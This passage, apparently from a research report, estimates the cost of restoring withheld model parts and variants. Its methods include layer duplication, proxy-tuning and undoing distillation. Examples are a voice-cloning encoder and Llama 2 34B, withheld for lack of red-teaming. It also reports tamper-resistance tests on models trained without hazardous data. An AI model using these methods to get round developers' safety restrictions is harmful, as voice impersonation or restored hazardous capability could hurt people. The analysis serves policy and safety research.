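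This argument has weakened because the same person can now upload the recording to a browser demo of Qwen3-TTS. Withholding the encoder still stops casual cloning with Voxtral, but it can prevent an impersonation only if the person doesn't try another model. Mistral published Voxtral about two months after Qwen3-TTS, so leaving out the encoder can have done little to limit the availability of cloning. ByteDance and Kyutai had a better case for withholding encoders in 2025, before either of the January releases.

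The opposing view is that the restriction mainly burdens legitimate users. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, the Hugging Face user twpc argues that ByteDance's decision stops the community from fully using and studying the model, and that publishing the encoder would help people find and fix vulnerabilities. The argument about vulnerabilities is weak because the encoder is dangerous when it works as intended, so there may be no bug to fix. The argument about access is more serious. A team building a detector for fake speech might want MegaTTS 3 samples in a thousand different voices, and under the official arrangement it has to wait for ByteDance to process each voice.

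Many people seem content with the restricted models. Hugging Face shows 150,981 downloads in a month for Kyutai TTS and 86,736 for Voxtral, though automated systems can inflate such counts. The developers who complained about Voxtral on Reddit, as Slator reported, may therefore be a minority with particular needs. No one has published a count of the impersonations the restrictions prevented, so any comparison of that benefit with the burden on developers relies on a guess.

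Kyutai's official route to voice cloning with its larger model places a considerable burden on some legitimate users, because it would require them to put their voice into a public dataset, where anybody could use it to impersonate them. A person about to lose their speech to illness, for example, might want a synthetic version of their own voice. Pocket TTS now lets them clone it on a laptop without publishing the recording.

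## Approximating a withheld model from released relatives

The encoders and decoders in the previous sections are small compared with the backbone. Sometimes a developer instead withholds a whole model, such as the largest size or the variant tuned for conversation, and publishes its relatives. Outsiders can then enlarge a smaller model, combine several models while they run, adapt a specialized model of the right size, or retrain a compressed model. These methods approximate a missing variant much more closely than a missing size.

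### Enlarging a smaller model

The layers of a language model's backbone all take in and output vectors of the same length, so a copy of one layer can be inserted anywhere in the stack. In depth up-scaling, a developer makes a model bigger by duplicating some of its layers and then continuing pretraining.

In late 2023, the Korean company Upstage used this method to build SOLAR 10.7B from Mistral 7B, another company's released model. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes the procedure:

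1. Make two copies of the 32-layer model.
2. Remove the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second.
3. Put the second copy on top of the first, which gives 48 layers.
4. Continue pretraining the whole model.

Data now passes through the original layers 1 to 24 and then through layers 9 to 32. Without the cuts, layer 32, which prepares vectors for the output head, would feed layer 1, which was trained to take token embeddings as input. The cuts reduce the mismatch at the join, and the further training corrects the rest.

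SOLAR averaged about 66 on six benchmarks, compared with 61 for Mistral 7B and 68 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 was an older model from a different company, so its score doesn't show what a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model would have scored.

Upstage didn't publish the number of added tokens. Users asked about it in *Data for Continued Pre-Training*, a discussion on the model's download page, but the person who replied declined to give training details because of the "high level of competition in this field".

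According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* documentation, the developers of this family of open models trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters by duplicating layers, and trained the result on 2 trillion more tokens. By the compute formula, the second stage took about 83,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $230,000 at $2.74 an hour. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens from scratch would take about seven times as many GPU-hours. An outsider could have enlarged and further trained the released 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, but would also have needed 2 trillion tokens of good text.

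Upstage later enlarged Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 14 billion parameters to 22 billion. *Solar Pro Preview*, Upstage's description of the result, claims performance comparable to Llama 3.1 70B.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes enlarging an 8-billion-parameter model to 48 layers by duplicating layers from the range 7 to 29. The developers chose these layers because each one changes the vectors passing through it only slightly, so a second copy does little damage. Before any further training, the enlarged model scored about the same as the original, which the developers took as a sign that they had picked the right layers. The similar score also means that any improvement has to come from the training that follows.

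Training an enlarged model can be cheap if the aim is modest. In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) compared several methods of enlarging Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 48, or 11.5 billion parameters, using only 1.5 billion tokens of training text. Training all the layers on that much text, as in the SOLAR method, would take about 72 H100 GPU-hours, or $200.

Their own method trains only the new layers. Each new layer starts as an average of its two neighbours. Neurons in the same position in those two layers may have different functions, so the method first matches neurons by the similarity of their weights. It also sets the new layer's output tables to zero so that the layer initially passes its input through unchanged. The method gave better overall results than the earlier methods.

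Cao and colleagues also found that new layers work best in the upper half of the model. Training them there takes less compute, and by the formula for frozen parameters, the whole run needs about a third less than training every layer.

### The limits of growth

Two recent studies suggest that an outsider can't keep enlarging a model until it reaches the missing size. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, assumed that the restorer has a public set of weights and doesn't know how much compute went into it. They made models wider instead of deeper, with a simple rule:

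new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros to the new size) + random noise

The noise lets each added neuron learn something different, and the factor of 0.4 stops the old weights from dominating. A model enlarged this way does not behave like the original at first, but it ended up better than models enlarged by a method that preserves the original behaviour.

The advantage over training from scratch disappeared beyond some growth factor, and doubling the parameter count was the most reliable choice. The benefit was also largest when the training budget stayed below 20 tokens per parameter, and it shrank as the budget rose. Developers of current models use far more than that (Falcon3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter). The largest model in these experiments had only 1.2 billion parameters, so the exact limit may be different for a flagship model.

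The second problem is how long developers train the models they release. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments and found that this formula fits the loss of a reused model:

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training, D₂ is the number added afterwards, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the enlarged model a better start, but it also moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each added token helps less. Every tenfold increase in D₁ moves the exponent by the same amount.

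Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They enlarged mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, to as many as 70 billion parameters. With the same extra compute, the enlarged models were 10.6 per cent more accurate than models trained from scratch. Final accuracy was higher when the original model had received more training.

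The findings are compatible, because a long-trained model can start so far ahead that it still performs better after a moderate amount of extra training, even though it improves more slowly. Equal extra compute is also the right comparison for an outsider, who gets the original model free. But it only compares two models trained further on the outsider's compute budget, while the developer used its own budget to train the withheld model.

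### Combining models at run time

Sometimes a developer publishes a large base model, which only continues text, and withholds the version tuned to answer questions. If a small model is available both before and after such tuning, an outsider can approximate the withheld version without any training, by measuring what the tuning changed in the small model and applying the same change to the large model's output.

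Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the method emulated fine-tuning. For each possible next token, it combines three probabilities:

log p = log p(large base) + [log p(small tuned) − log p(small base)] − log Z

The bracket contains the effect of the tuning, and Z is whatever number makes the final probabilities add up to 1. One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "Paris" (correct) and "1955" (the right year, but not an answer to the question), with these invented probabilities:

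| Model | "Paris" | "1955" |
|---|---|---|
| Large base | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Small base | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Small tuned | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, the sums before subtracting log Z are:

"Paris": −1.20 + [−0.11 − (−0.92)] = −0.39

"1955": −0.36 + [−2.30 − (−0.51)] = −2.15

Undoing the logarithms gives 0.675 and 0.117. Dividing each by their total, 0.792, gives "Paris" a probability of 85 per cent and "1955" one of 15 per cent. The large base model gave "1955" the higher probability, but the combination gives it to "Paris", which answers the question.

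The method can also correct the small model's factual errors. If both small models preferred the wrong city to the same degree, that preference would cancel out in the bracket, and the large model would decide between the cities. Mitchell and colleagues found that the combination achieved nearly 70 per cent of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model offers over a small one, averaged over three model families with GPT-4 as the judge.

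In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a nearly identical method on Llama 2, for which Meta had published both the untuned and tuned versions of every size they used. Proxy-tuning adds and subtracts the raw scores from the output heads instead of the log-probabilities, which gives the same final probabilities. When 7-billion-parameter models steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, the method closed 88 per cent of the average performance gap between that model and its tuned version.

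That average makes the combination look better than it is, because it includes a truthfulness test on which the combination beat Meta's tuned model and takes the untuned 70-billion-parameter model as its starting point. An outsider who already has the small tuned model needs to know how much the combination improves on that model.

| Test | Small tuned model, 7B | Combination with 70B base | Tuned 70B |
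|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions) | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| CodexEval (writing Python functions) | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 (data-science programming) | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Measured this way, the combination covered about 70 per cent of the distance on open-ended instructions and 31 per cent on arithmetic. For the two programming tests, the tuned models were versions of Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on code. The combination hardly helped on Python functions and lowered the score on data-science programming. Tuning for conversation mostly changes style and willingness to answer, and these changes transfer well between model sizes. Code training adds a skill, and the change taken from the 7-billion-parameter model reflects only what a model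 of that size could learn.

Running the combination takes one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small ones, which is about 20 per cent more computation than running the large model alone. The weights of all three take up 168 gigabytes, so three H100s are enough, at about $8 an hour. The outsider can also apply the method to a model offered only online, if the service returns probabilities. Liu and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events this way, using only the five most likely tokens at each step.

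The models originally had to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that restriction by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

None of this helps if the large base model is withheld. The formula requires that model's probabilities for every token, and smaller models in the same family can't supply them.

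### A specialist of the missing size

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Its paper also reported results for a 34-billion-parameter version, which Meta withheld, citing a lack of time for sufficient red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). In August, Meta released Code Llama, a family of programming models that included one made by training the withheld model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. An altered version of the withheld weights was therefore public within about five weeks, but Meta never published the general version.

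Outsiders could get the specialized code model for free and train it further on ordinary text to recover a general model. If 10 billion tokens were enough, which is a guess, this would take about 1,400 H100 GPU-hours, or $3,900. Training a 34-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did, would take about 283,000 GPU-hours, or $780,000. Further training would take so much less compute because the code model started from the complete general model. The code training probably preserved some of the general ability and erased some, so this case falls between a dormant capability and a missing one.

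The run-time formula could approximate the withheld model without training. Adding the scores of Llama 2 13B to those of Code Llama 34B and subtracting those of Code Llama 13B should remove some of the effect of the code training. This may not work well, because the programming tests above showed weak transfer between model sizes.

Withholding the 34-billion-parameter model did little to limit what people could do with Llama 2, because the stronger 70-billion-parameter model was already public. It mainly affected people with limited hardware, since at 4 bits per parameter the 34-billion model takes up 17 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, while the 70-billion model is too large. Withholding a medium-sized model is therefore a safety measure only if no larger model from the same family is available.

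### Retraining a distilled image model

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. The German company Black Forest Labs used it in 2024 for FLUX.1, a family of image generators with 12 billion parameters. The company offered the strongest version, pro, only through its online service, and published the weights of two distilled versions, schnell and dev. Schnell makes a picture in four steps or fewer and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Dev needs more steps and makes better pictures, but its licence is non-commercial.

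A model distilled for speed is hard to train further. Schnell learned to produce a picture in very few steps instead of removing noise in many small ones, and ordinary training on new pictures gradually destroys that ability. Someone who wants a flexible base model can accept the loss and keep training until schnell behaves like an undistilled model, which needs more steps per picture but responds well to further training.

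A developer known as lodestones did this to make Chroma. He also replaced a part of schnell that used 3.3 billion parameters to record how far the noise removal had progressed, according to immers.cloud's *Chroma1-HD* page. The replacement has 250 million parameters, which reduces the model to 8.9 billion. He trained the model on 5 million pictures selected from 20 million. His project page, *Chroma*, lists "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts" among the aims. lodestones' *Chroma1-Base* has the same permissive licence as schnell, which dev's terms would not have allowed.

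While Chroma was still training, its project page listed the compute used as more than 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $16,000. The final release note, reposted on Diffus' *Chroma* page, put the total at about 105,000 GPU-hours, or $290,000. The early figure understates the cost of undoing FLUX.1's distillation by a factor of about 17.

The final figure is probably higher than the compute needed to reverse the distillation alone, because it also covers training a family of models and teaching them subjects that schnell lacked. Although the project started from a released relative, it used ten times the 10,560 H100 GPU-hours that Chen and colleagues needed for a complete text-to-image system, though their generator had only 2 billion parameters.

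Chroma differs from FLUX.1 pro in architecture and data. Its creator, lodestones, offers it as a neutral starting point, without the final tuning that makes pictures more attractive, so that users can add their own. He doesn't compare it with pro in the release note. Black Forest Labs hasn't published the GPU-hours for FLUX.1, so the share of the original compute that Chroma used is also unknown.

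### The price of a missing size

A scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls with its size and training data, gives a rough price for making up a difference in size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly.

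Suppose Meta had released Llama 2 13B and kept the 70-billion model. Both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so only the middle term differs:

13B: 1.69 + 0.148 + 0.148 = 1.986

70B: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.148 = 1.921

The gap of about 0.064 means the larger model gives the correct next token a probability about 7 per cent higher on average. Meta's tuned versions of these two models differed much more on the arithmetic problems in the tests by Liu and colleagues, scoring 32.4 and 51.8.

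An outsider can close the gap in loss by training the small model on more tokens, which reduces the last term. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that term would have to fall from 0.148 to 0.083. Solving for D gives 15.5 trillion tokens, 13.5 trillion more than the model has been trained on. The table gives results for this and other starting points, again at 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed.

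| Route to the loss of the 70B model | Additional tokens | H100 GPU-hours | Price | Compute relative to the 70B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the 7B model longer | 105 trillion | 3.1 million | $8.4 million | 5.2 |
| Train the 13B model longer | 13.5 trillion | 733,000 | $2.0 million | 1.3 |
| Double the 13B model to 26B, then train | 3.0 trillion | 325,000 | $890,000 | 0.6 |
| Train a 70B model from scratch | 2.0 trillion | 583,000 | $1.6 million | 1 |

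Training the 13-billion model until it matched the withheld one would cost more than training the withheld one again. The lower figure for doubling its size first is optimistic, because that row assumes the enlarged model immediately reaches the loss of a 26-billion model trained on 2 trillion tokens. In practice, an enlarged model starts at about the small model's loss and, by Liew and Kato's formula, then improves more slowly than a model trained from scratch.

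These figures depend heavily on the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them from the same experiments in 2024 and got a formula that predicts worse results for small models. Under that formula, the 7-billion model could never match the 70-billion one, the 13-billion model would need far more text than exists, and the doubled model would use over twice the compute of the 70-billion run. Both sets of figures are also extrapolations, since the largest model in the original experiments had 16 billion parameters.

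The calculation holds data quality and training method fixed. In practice, new small models often beat old large ones because developers have improved both. These improvements make training from scratch cheaper, whether or not a developer has released a relative of the withheld model.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

When Meta released the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick in April 2025, it announced but withheld a much larger flagship, Behemoth. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, said Behemoth was still training but already outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

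All three are mixture-of-experts models. The newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists Maverick at 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active for each token. Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion, with 288 billion active. Growing Maverick into Behemoth would require about five times as many total parameters and 17 times as many active ones, far beyond the doubling that Mallik and colleagues found reliable. The run-time method needs Behemoth's probabilities, and Meta has released neither its weights nor a specialist of the same size.

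Undoing distillation can't recover Behemoth from Maverick either. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) describes Behemoth as a model that teaches other models, so Maverick, like schnell, is a student of a withheld teacher. But schnell's weights can hold all the capabilities of an undistilled FLUX.1 of the same size, whereas Maverick is too small to hold all of Behemoth's.

Distillation within a family saves a developer who holds the large model a great deal of training data. The developers of Kanana, a Korean–English family, cut down their 8-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller version to imitate the original. *Kanana* (2025) reports that this produced a better 2.1-billion-parameter model than training one from scratch on ten times as much data. An outsider who has only the smaller model can't reverse the process to recover the larger one.

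The remaining option is to train a new model. For a mixture of experts, the compute formula counts the parameters used for each token. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size Meta gave for its Llama 4 data, its training needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 36 million GPU-hours on H100s and cost about $100 million.

Fortune's *why meta reportedly delayed its behemoth ai model rollout*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in May 2025 that Meta had moved Behemoth's release from June to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. By April 2026 it had neither released nor formally cancelled Behemoth, according to Codersera's blog post *why llama 4 is a disaster*. That month Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model, and *Life After Llama* describes the launch as a move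 away from the open-weight strategy behind Llama. A later release of Behemoth therefore looks unlikely.

Meta reportedly withheld Behemoth because its quality was disappointing, so the case doesn't show how hard people would work to rebuild a flagship model they badly wanted. Even a perfect reconstruction would only have matched the standard of early 2025.

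## Measuring restoration cost in compute, data and skill

Chroma's developer published two compute figures for the project, 6,000 and 105,000 H100 GPU-hours. Both may have been right when written, but anyone who relied on the first would have badly underestimated the compute the project needed. Most published figures for restoration are similarly hard to use because each team decides for itself what to count.

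### What a cost figure should state

A cost figure is useful if a reader can tell what the money bought and what the restorer already had. That takes six pieces of information:

- The capability, and the score that counts as restored. "Chameleon can generate images again" describes both the 4 GPU-hour repair and the 5,376 GPU-hour one. "GenEval 0.39, the score of the withheld original" is a target that a run either reaches or misses.
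- The released starting point, including every borrowed part. LLaMA-Omni needed Whisper's encoder as well as Llama 3.1, and would have cost more if OpenAI had kept Whisper private.
- All the training runs, including the failures and the small experiments that settled the design.
- The data, with its source and the work of collecting, cleaning or generating it. The first LLaVA team had GPT-4 write 150,000 examples, which later teams could simply download.
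- The hours people worked, and how experienced they were.
- Any damage to the model's other abilities.

Damage can go unnoticed if it affects an ability nobody tested. The Anole team describes such a case in the ICLR post. After fine-tuning on a mixture of text-only and text-to-image examples, the model could still generate and describe images. However, it could no longer combine text and images in one answer, a loss that a test of image quality alone would not have revealed.

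A drop in benchmark score can also exaggerate the damage to a model. When Zhan and Derr trained their finished Inverse-LLaVA model on 5,580 captioned pictures, its MMBench score fell from 62.6 to 29.9, largely because its answer format changed. Accepting lower-case letters, which the scoring program had rejected, raised the score to 55.8. A short round of training on 1 per cent of the original instructions raised it to 61.6 under the normal scoring rules. At the speed of the main run, that round would take about 0.4 GPU-hours and cost a dollar. The cost of a restoration should include such repairs.

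### A curve instead of a single number

Even a complete figure gives the price of only one level of quality. Two definitions make the relationship explicit:

Q(B) = the highest quality that any method reaches for a total cost of B or less

C(q) = the smallest B for which Q(B) is at least q

Q(B) gives the quality reached by spending B, and its inverse, C(q), gives the spending needed to reach quality q. The restoration cost is therefore defined only for a chosen q.

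Zhan and Derr published scores for five checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from their main training run, which give part of such a curve. The GPU-hours below are estimates based on an even pace of training, and the prices are based on a rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour. OCRBench tests how well a model reads text in images.

| Share of the run | H100 GPU-hours | Price | OCRBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
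| 5% | 2.0 | $5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.9 | $11 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 9.9 | $27 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 19.7 | $54 | 29.8 |
| 100% | 39.5 | $108 | 31.0 |

If 25 per cent counts as restored, this method costs $27 or slightly less. Reaching 30 per cent costs between $54 and $108. The table gives no price for 50 per cent because the scores level off far below it, so a restorer would probably need a different method.

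Other abilities had different curves. On the reasoning part of the MME benchmark, the model's score fell from 352 a quarter of the way through the run to 279 at the end. Most of that decline came from translation questions, where the final model answered "No" to 39 out of 40.

The early points on the curve probably overstate the compute needed for modest quality. Training normally makes large changes to the weights at first and smaller ones towards the end. The small final changes often improve the result, but a checkpoint from the middle of a long run lacks them. Someone who planned a 10 GPU-hour run from the start would fit the whole schedule into that time and might do better than 26.8 per cent.

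A full curve also has to cover different methods. Chameleon's image quality jumps at about 4 GPU-hours and then stays nearly flat while the backbone is frozen. The next well-documented point is Lumina-mGPT, at 5,376 GPU-hours. Quoting either number alone would hide the long flat stretch between them.

### What the final training run leaves out

The best-known example of a misread training cost is that of V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, training cost $5.576 million.

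The figure is credible for what it covers. The compute formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the chips would have run at about a third of their 16-bit rating during pretraining.

But DeepSeek also wrote that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one feature of a model to see whether it matters.) The company had already tested two of the main design features in its previous model, V2. Part of the final tuning transferred reasoning skills from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't include training that model. The total also excludes salaries.

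DeepSeek stated these limits beside the number, but readers often see the number elsewhere. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025), for instance, compares it with an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 "significantly more cost-efficient", but its entry on the model doesn't mention the exclusions.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the excluded work cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that developing a model usually takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which would put V3 between $6.7 million and $22 million. That estimate relied mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. Most of the newer figures in the table are higher. Those for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), and the rest come from *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut,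 Landrieu and colleagues, 2026).

| Project or company | Final runs as a share of the total | Total as a multiple of the final runs | Basis of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2025 report | About 67% | 1.5 | Environmental impact of the project |
| BLOOM | 31% | 3.2 | Work on the final computing cluster only |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.4 | A year of company research spending on compute |
| OLMo, 2026 report | 18% | 5.6 | Compute for the project |
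| Z.ai | 12.3% | 8.1 | A year of company research spending on compute |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 10.4 | A year of company research spending on compute |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Over 25 | Compute for the project |

The company figures overstate the overhead of a single model because they include basic research and unreleased models, while the BLOOM figure understates it because it leaves out work done on other machines.

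Moshi has the most detailed records. Kyutai built the 7-billion-parameter speech model in nine months, using about 3 million H100 GPU-hours for the whole project, and gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the logs of 3,534 training runs. Of these runs, 1,472 failed, but most of them used little compute. Failed runs and debugging together used almost 14 per cent of the compute. Design work and tuning used 71 per cent, so an estimate that counts only the final run and the failed runs omits the largest share.

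The overhead also varied widely between Moshi's parts. The final run took 15.5 per cent of the total compute for the language model, which has a fairly standard design, but only 0.9 per cent for the audio tokenizer. MegaTTS 3's missing encoder is half of a network similar to the tokenizer, so even if somebody published the length of the replacement encoder's final run, the first team's total compute could have been many times higher.

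People who come later can skip much of that search. Kyutai made Moshi's data generator by modifying the finished main model. Final runs took 8 to 11 per cent of the compute in the generator's two training phases, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in the same phases of the main model. Most restorers also start with a working model related to the component they want, and they often have a paper describing that component. Denain and Wu similarly expected follower companies to experiment less than leaders. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

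Restoration needs two cost figures, because the first team to restore a component also has to find a method, while a later team with working instructions needs little more than the final run. For Chameleon's output head, the 4 GPU-hours are what a later team would need. The total for the Anole team, which had to find the method, is unknown.

Teams that keep careful records still miss some of their compute. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a paper on training data, reports 859,000 logged H100 GPU-hours but estimates the true total at about 1.2 million because failures and some other work went unrecorded. Zhan and Derr set a good example on a smaller scale. Their main run took 39.5 GPU-hours, or 42.4 with two discarded attempts, and they list what both figures exclude, such as setup and unlogged failures. The experiments that settled their design took additional compute.

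Estimates based on a count of operations can also be too low if the chips don't reach the assumed 40 per cent of their rated speed. Denain and Wu used 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on H800s, which would multiply the GPU-hours by 1.1 to 2.7. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because the chips often sit idle between jobs.

### Labour and skill

Leaving out labour distorts cost estimates most for the cheapest restorations. If one engineer, at $100 an hour, spent two weeks finding and repairing the fault in Chameleon's output head, the labour would cost $8,000, or 2,000 times the $4 compute cost. The same labour would add less than 3 per cent to Chroma's $290,000 compute cost. The hours are hypothetical, but labour almost certainly costs more than compute in any restoration that takes a few dozen GPU-hours.

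Even for large models, labour costs are hard to find. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* includes research staff costs for only four models, partly because its method requires a list of contributors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, separated staff costs from compute costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but couldn't for Anthropic.

Skill needs its own measure because money doesn't convert directly into it. An expert might spot abnormal values in an output head within an hour, while a beginner might never think to look there. The simplest measure is a log of the hours that people with different levels of experience spend working toward the same score from the same released weights.

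A trial with novices would be more informative, provided it counts the people who fail. Suppose ten novices each get up to 100 hours, and four of them succeed after an average of 40 hours. Reporting "40 hours" would be misleading because the ten people worked 760 hours in total, or 190 for each success. The median time is unknown because more than half never finished.

A third indicator is whether working code is public. A paper describing the method saves the restorer some thinking, but most of the programming remains unless there is also a script that runs. The Anole team published its training scripts and documentation along with the model, so repeating the repair takes far less skill than discovering it did, and downloading the repaired weights takes hardly any skill.

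There is little evidence on skill, and most of it is indirect. In Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), experienced developers estimate that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute. BLOOM took dozens of contributors a year, though they also had to build the training software and collect the text. The comparison suggests that the work has become easier for experts, but the estimate is an opinion and doesn't cover how many hours anyone else would need. The playbook also rates two widely used training programs, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, as hard for beginners to extend and debug.

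Expertise doesn't prevent expensive mistakes either. The same developers had to restart training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, after 1 trillion tokens. By the compute formula, that much training takes about 12,500 H100 GPU-hours, or $34,000, which is more than the cost of most restorations described so far.

Published accounts of restorations usually name the chips and the dataset but give little detail about working hours. Chroma shows that one developer can lead a large project, and Align-Anything shows that a second team could repeat the Chameleon repair. Neither shows how many less experienced people could do the same.

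### What failed attempts reveal

Published costs also come mostly from projects that worked. As Hugging Face puts it, training reports "only show what worked". If a fraction p of projects succeeds, the average spending behind each success is

cost of a success + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failure

If each attempt costs $1,000 and one in five succeeds, the successful team reports $1,000, but the five attempts together cost $5,000. The $5,000 figure is the better estimate for someone deciding whether to try.

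Counting only successful attempts understates the restoration cost to a particular person because it leaves out failed attempts. It may still be a fair measure for a developer deciding whether to withhold a component if restorers share their work. Many people may try at once, and anyone who succeeds can publish the weights for others to download.

If somebody reaches quality q for $1,000, C(q) is at most $1,000. If somebody spends $1,000 and fails, C(q) could still be $10, because another method might work at that price. The failure shows only that the method they tried needs at least $1,000, if it can work at all.

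The Anole team's first attempt at full training produced only stripes. By the compute formula, that run needed about three times as many operations as the successful training of the output head. A developer who had tested only full training would have concluded that the disabled head was a fairly strong barrier.

A developer can accurately describe a failed restoration attempt by stating how much training the model withstood. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this for language models whose training data left out a hazardous subject. The models resisted attempts to teach them that subject for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps.

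Giving both numbers matters because the size of a step varies:

tokens = steps × texts per step × tokens per text

Ten thousand training steps cover at most 328 million tokens if each step uses 16 texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and a quarter of that if each step uses 4. Two models that both "withstood 10,000 steps" may therefore have undergone very different tests. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to compare between studies, so they also compare the number of different examples used and the product of steps and texts per step.

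The step and token counts still don't establish the cost of restoration. The test took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the models' original training. It was longer than earlier tests of this kind, but small compared with the budgets of many restorations. The result doesn't show what would happen after 1,000 GPU-hours or with a different method. The team also plotted the average of four attempts, whereas a real attacker would keep the best one. A developer who reports such a test should give the methods, the budget for each, the number of attempts and the highest score reached, but should not claim from these that restoration "costs at least" that much.

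### The cases compared

The GPU-hours in the table below can't be used to rank difficulty, because the chips differ, the quality scores measure different things, and some figures cover far more of the work than others. Only the rows for Lumina-mGPT and Llama 2 include a comparison between the rebuilt capability and the original. None of the figures include labour, so the last column lists only other gaps.

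| Case | Trainable parameters | Data | GPU-hours | Quality reached | Missing from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B, output head only | 33.6 million | 5,859 pictures | 4 (A100) | Recognisable pictures | Benchmark score, earlier runs |
| Chameleon 7B, all parameters (Lumina-mGPT) | 7 billion | 10 million image-text pairs | 5,376 (A100) | GenEval 0.56, original 0.39 | Size of the model that got the score, runs that diverged |
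| New decoder and adapted encoder, from DINOv2 | 42 million in the decoder, plus the adapter and encoder | 1.28 million pictures | 576 (A100) | Reconstruction FID 0.26 | Design experiments, generator for new pictures |
| Image output for a 1.5B language model (Tong and colleagues) | About 3.9 billion | 61 million pictures processed | 250 to 1,300 (H100, estimate) | GenEval 0.495 | Measured GPU-hours, training of the decoder |
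| LLaVA-1.5 | 13 billion | 558,000 captions and 665,000 instructions | 208 (A100, apparently for the 13B version) | 78.5 on VQAv2 (7B version) | Cost and score for the same model size |
| Inverse-LLaVA | 348 million | 665,000 instructions | 42.4 (H100, with two discarded attempts) | 78.5 on VQAv2 | Setup, unlogged failures, design experiments |
| LLaMA-Omni | About 8 billion, plus the adapter and speech decoder | 200,000 spoken instructions and answers | Under 288 (L40) | Spoken answers after as little as 226 milliseconds | Compute for synthesising the training speech |
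| Replacement encoder for MegaTTS 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No independent test | Nearly everything |
| SOLAR 10.7B, enlarged from Mistral 7B | 10.7 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | About 66 on six benchmarks, Mistral 7B 61 | Number of added tokens |
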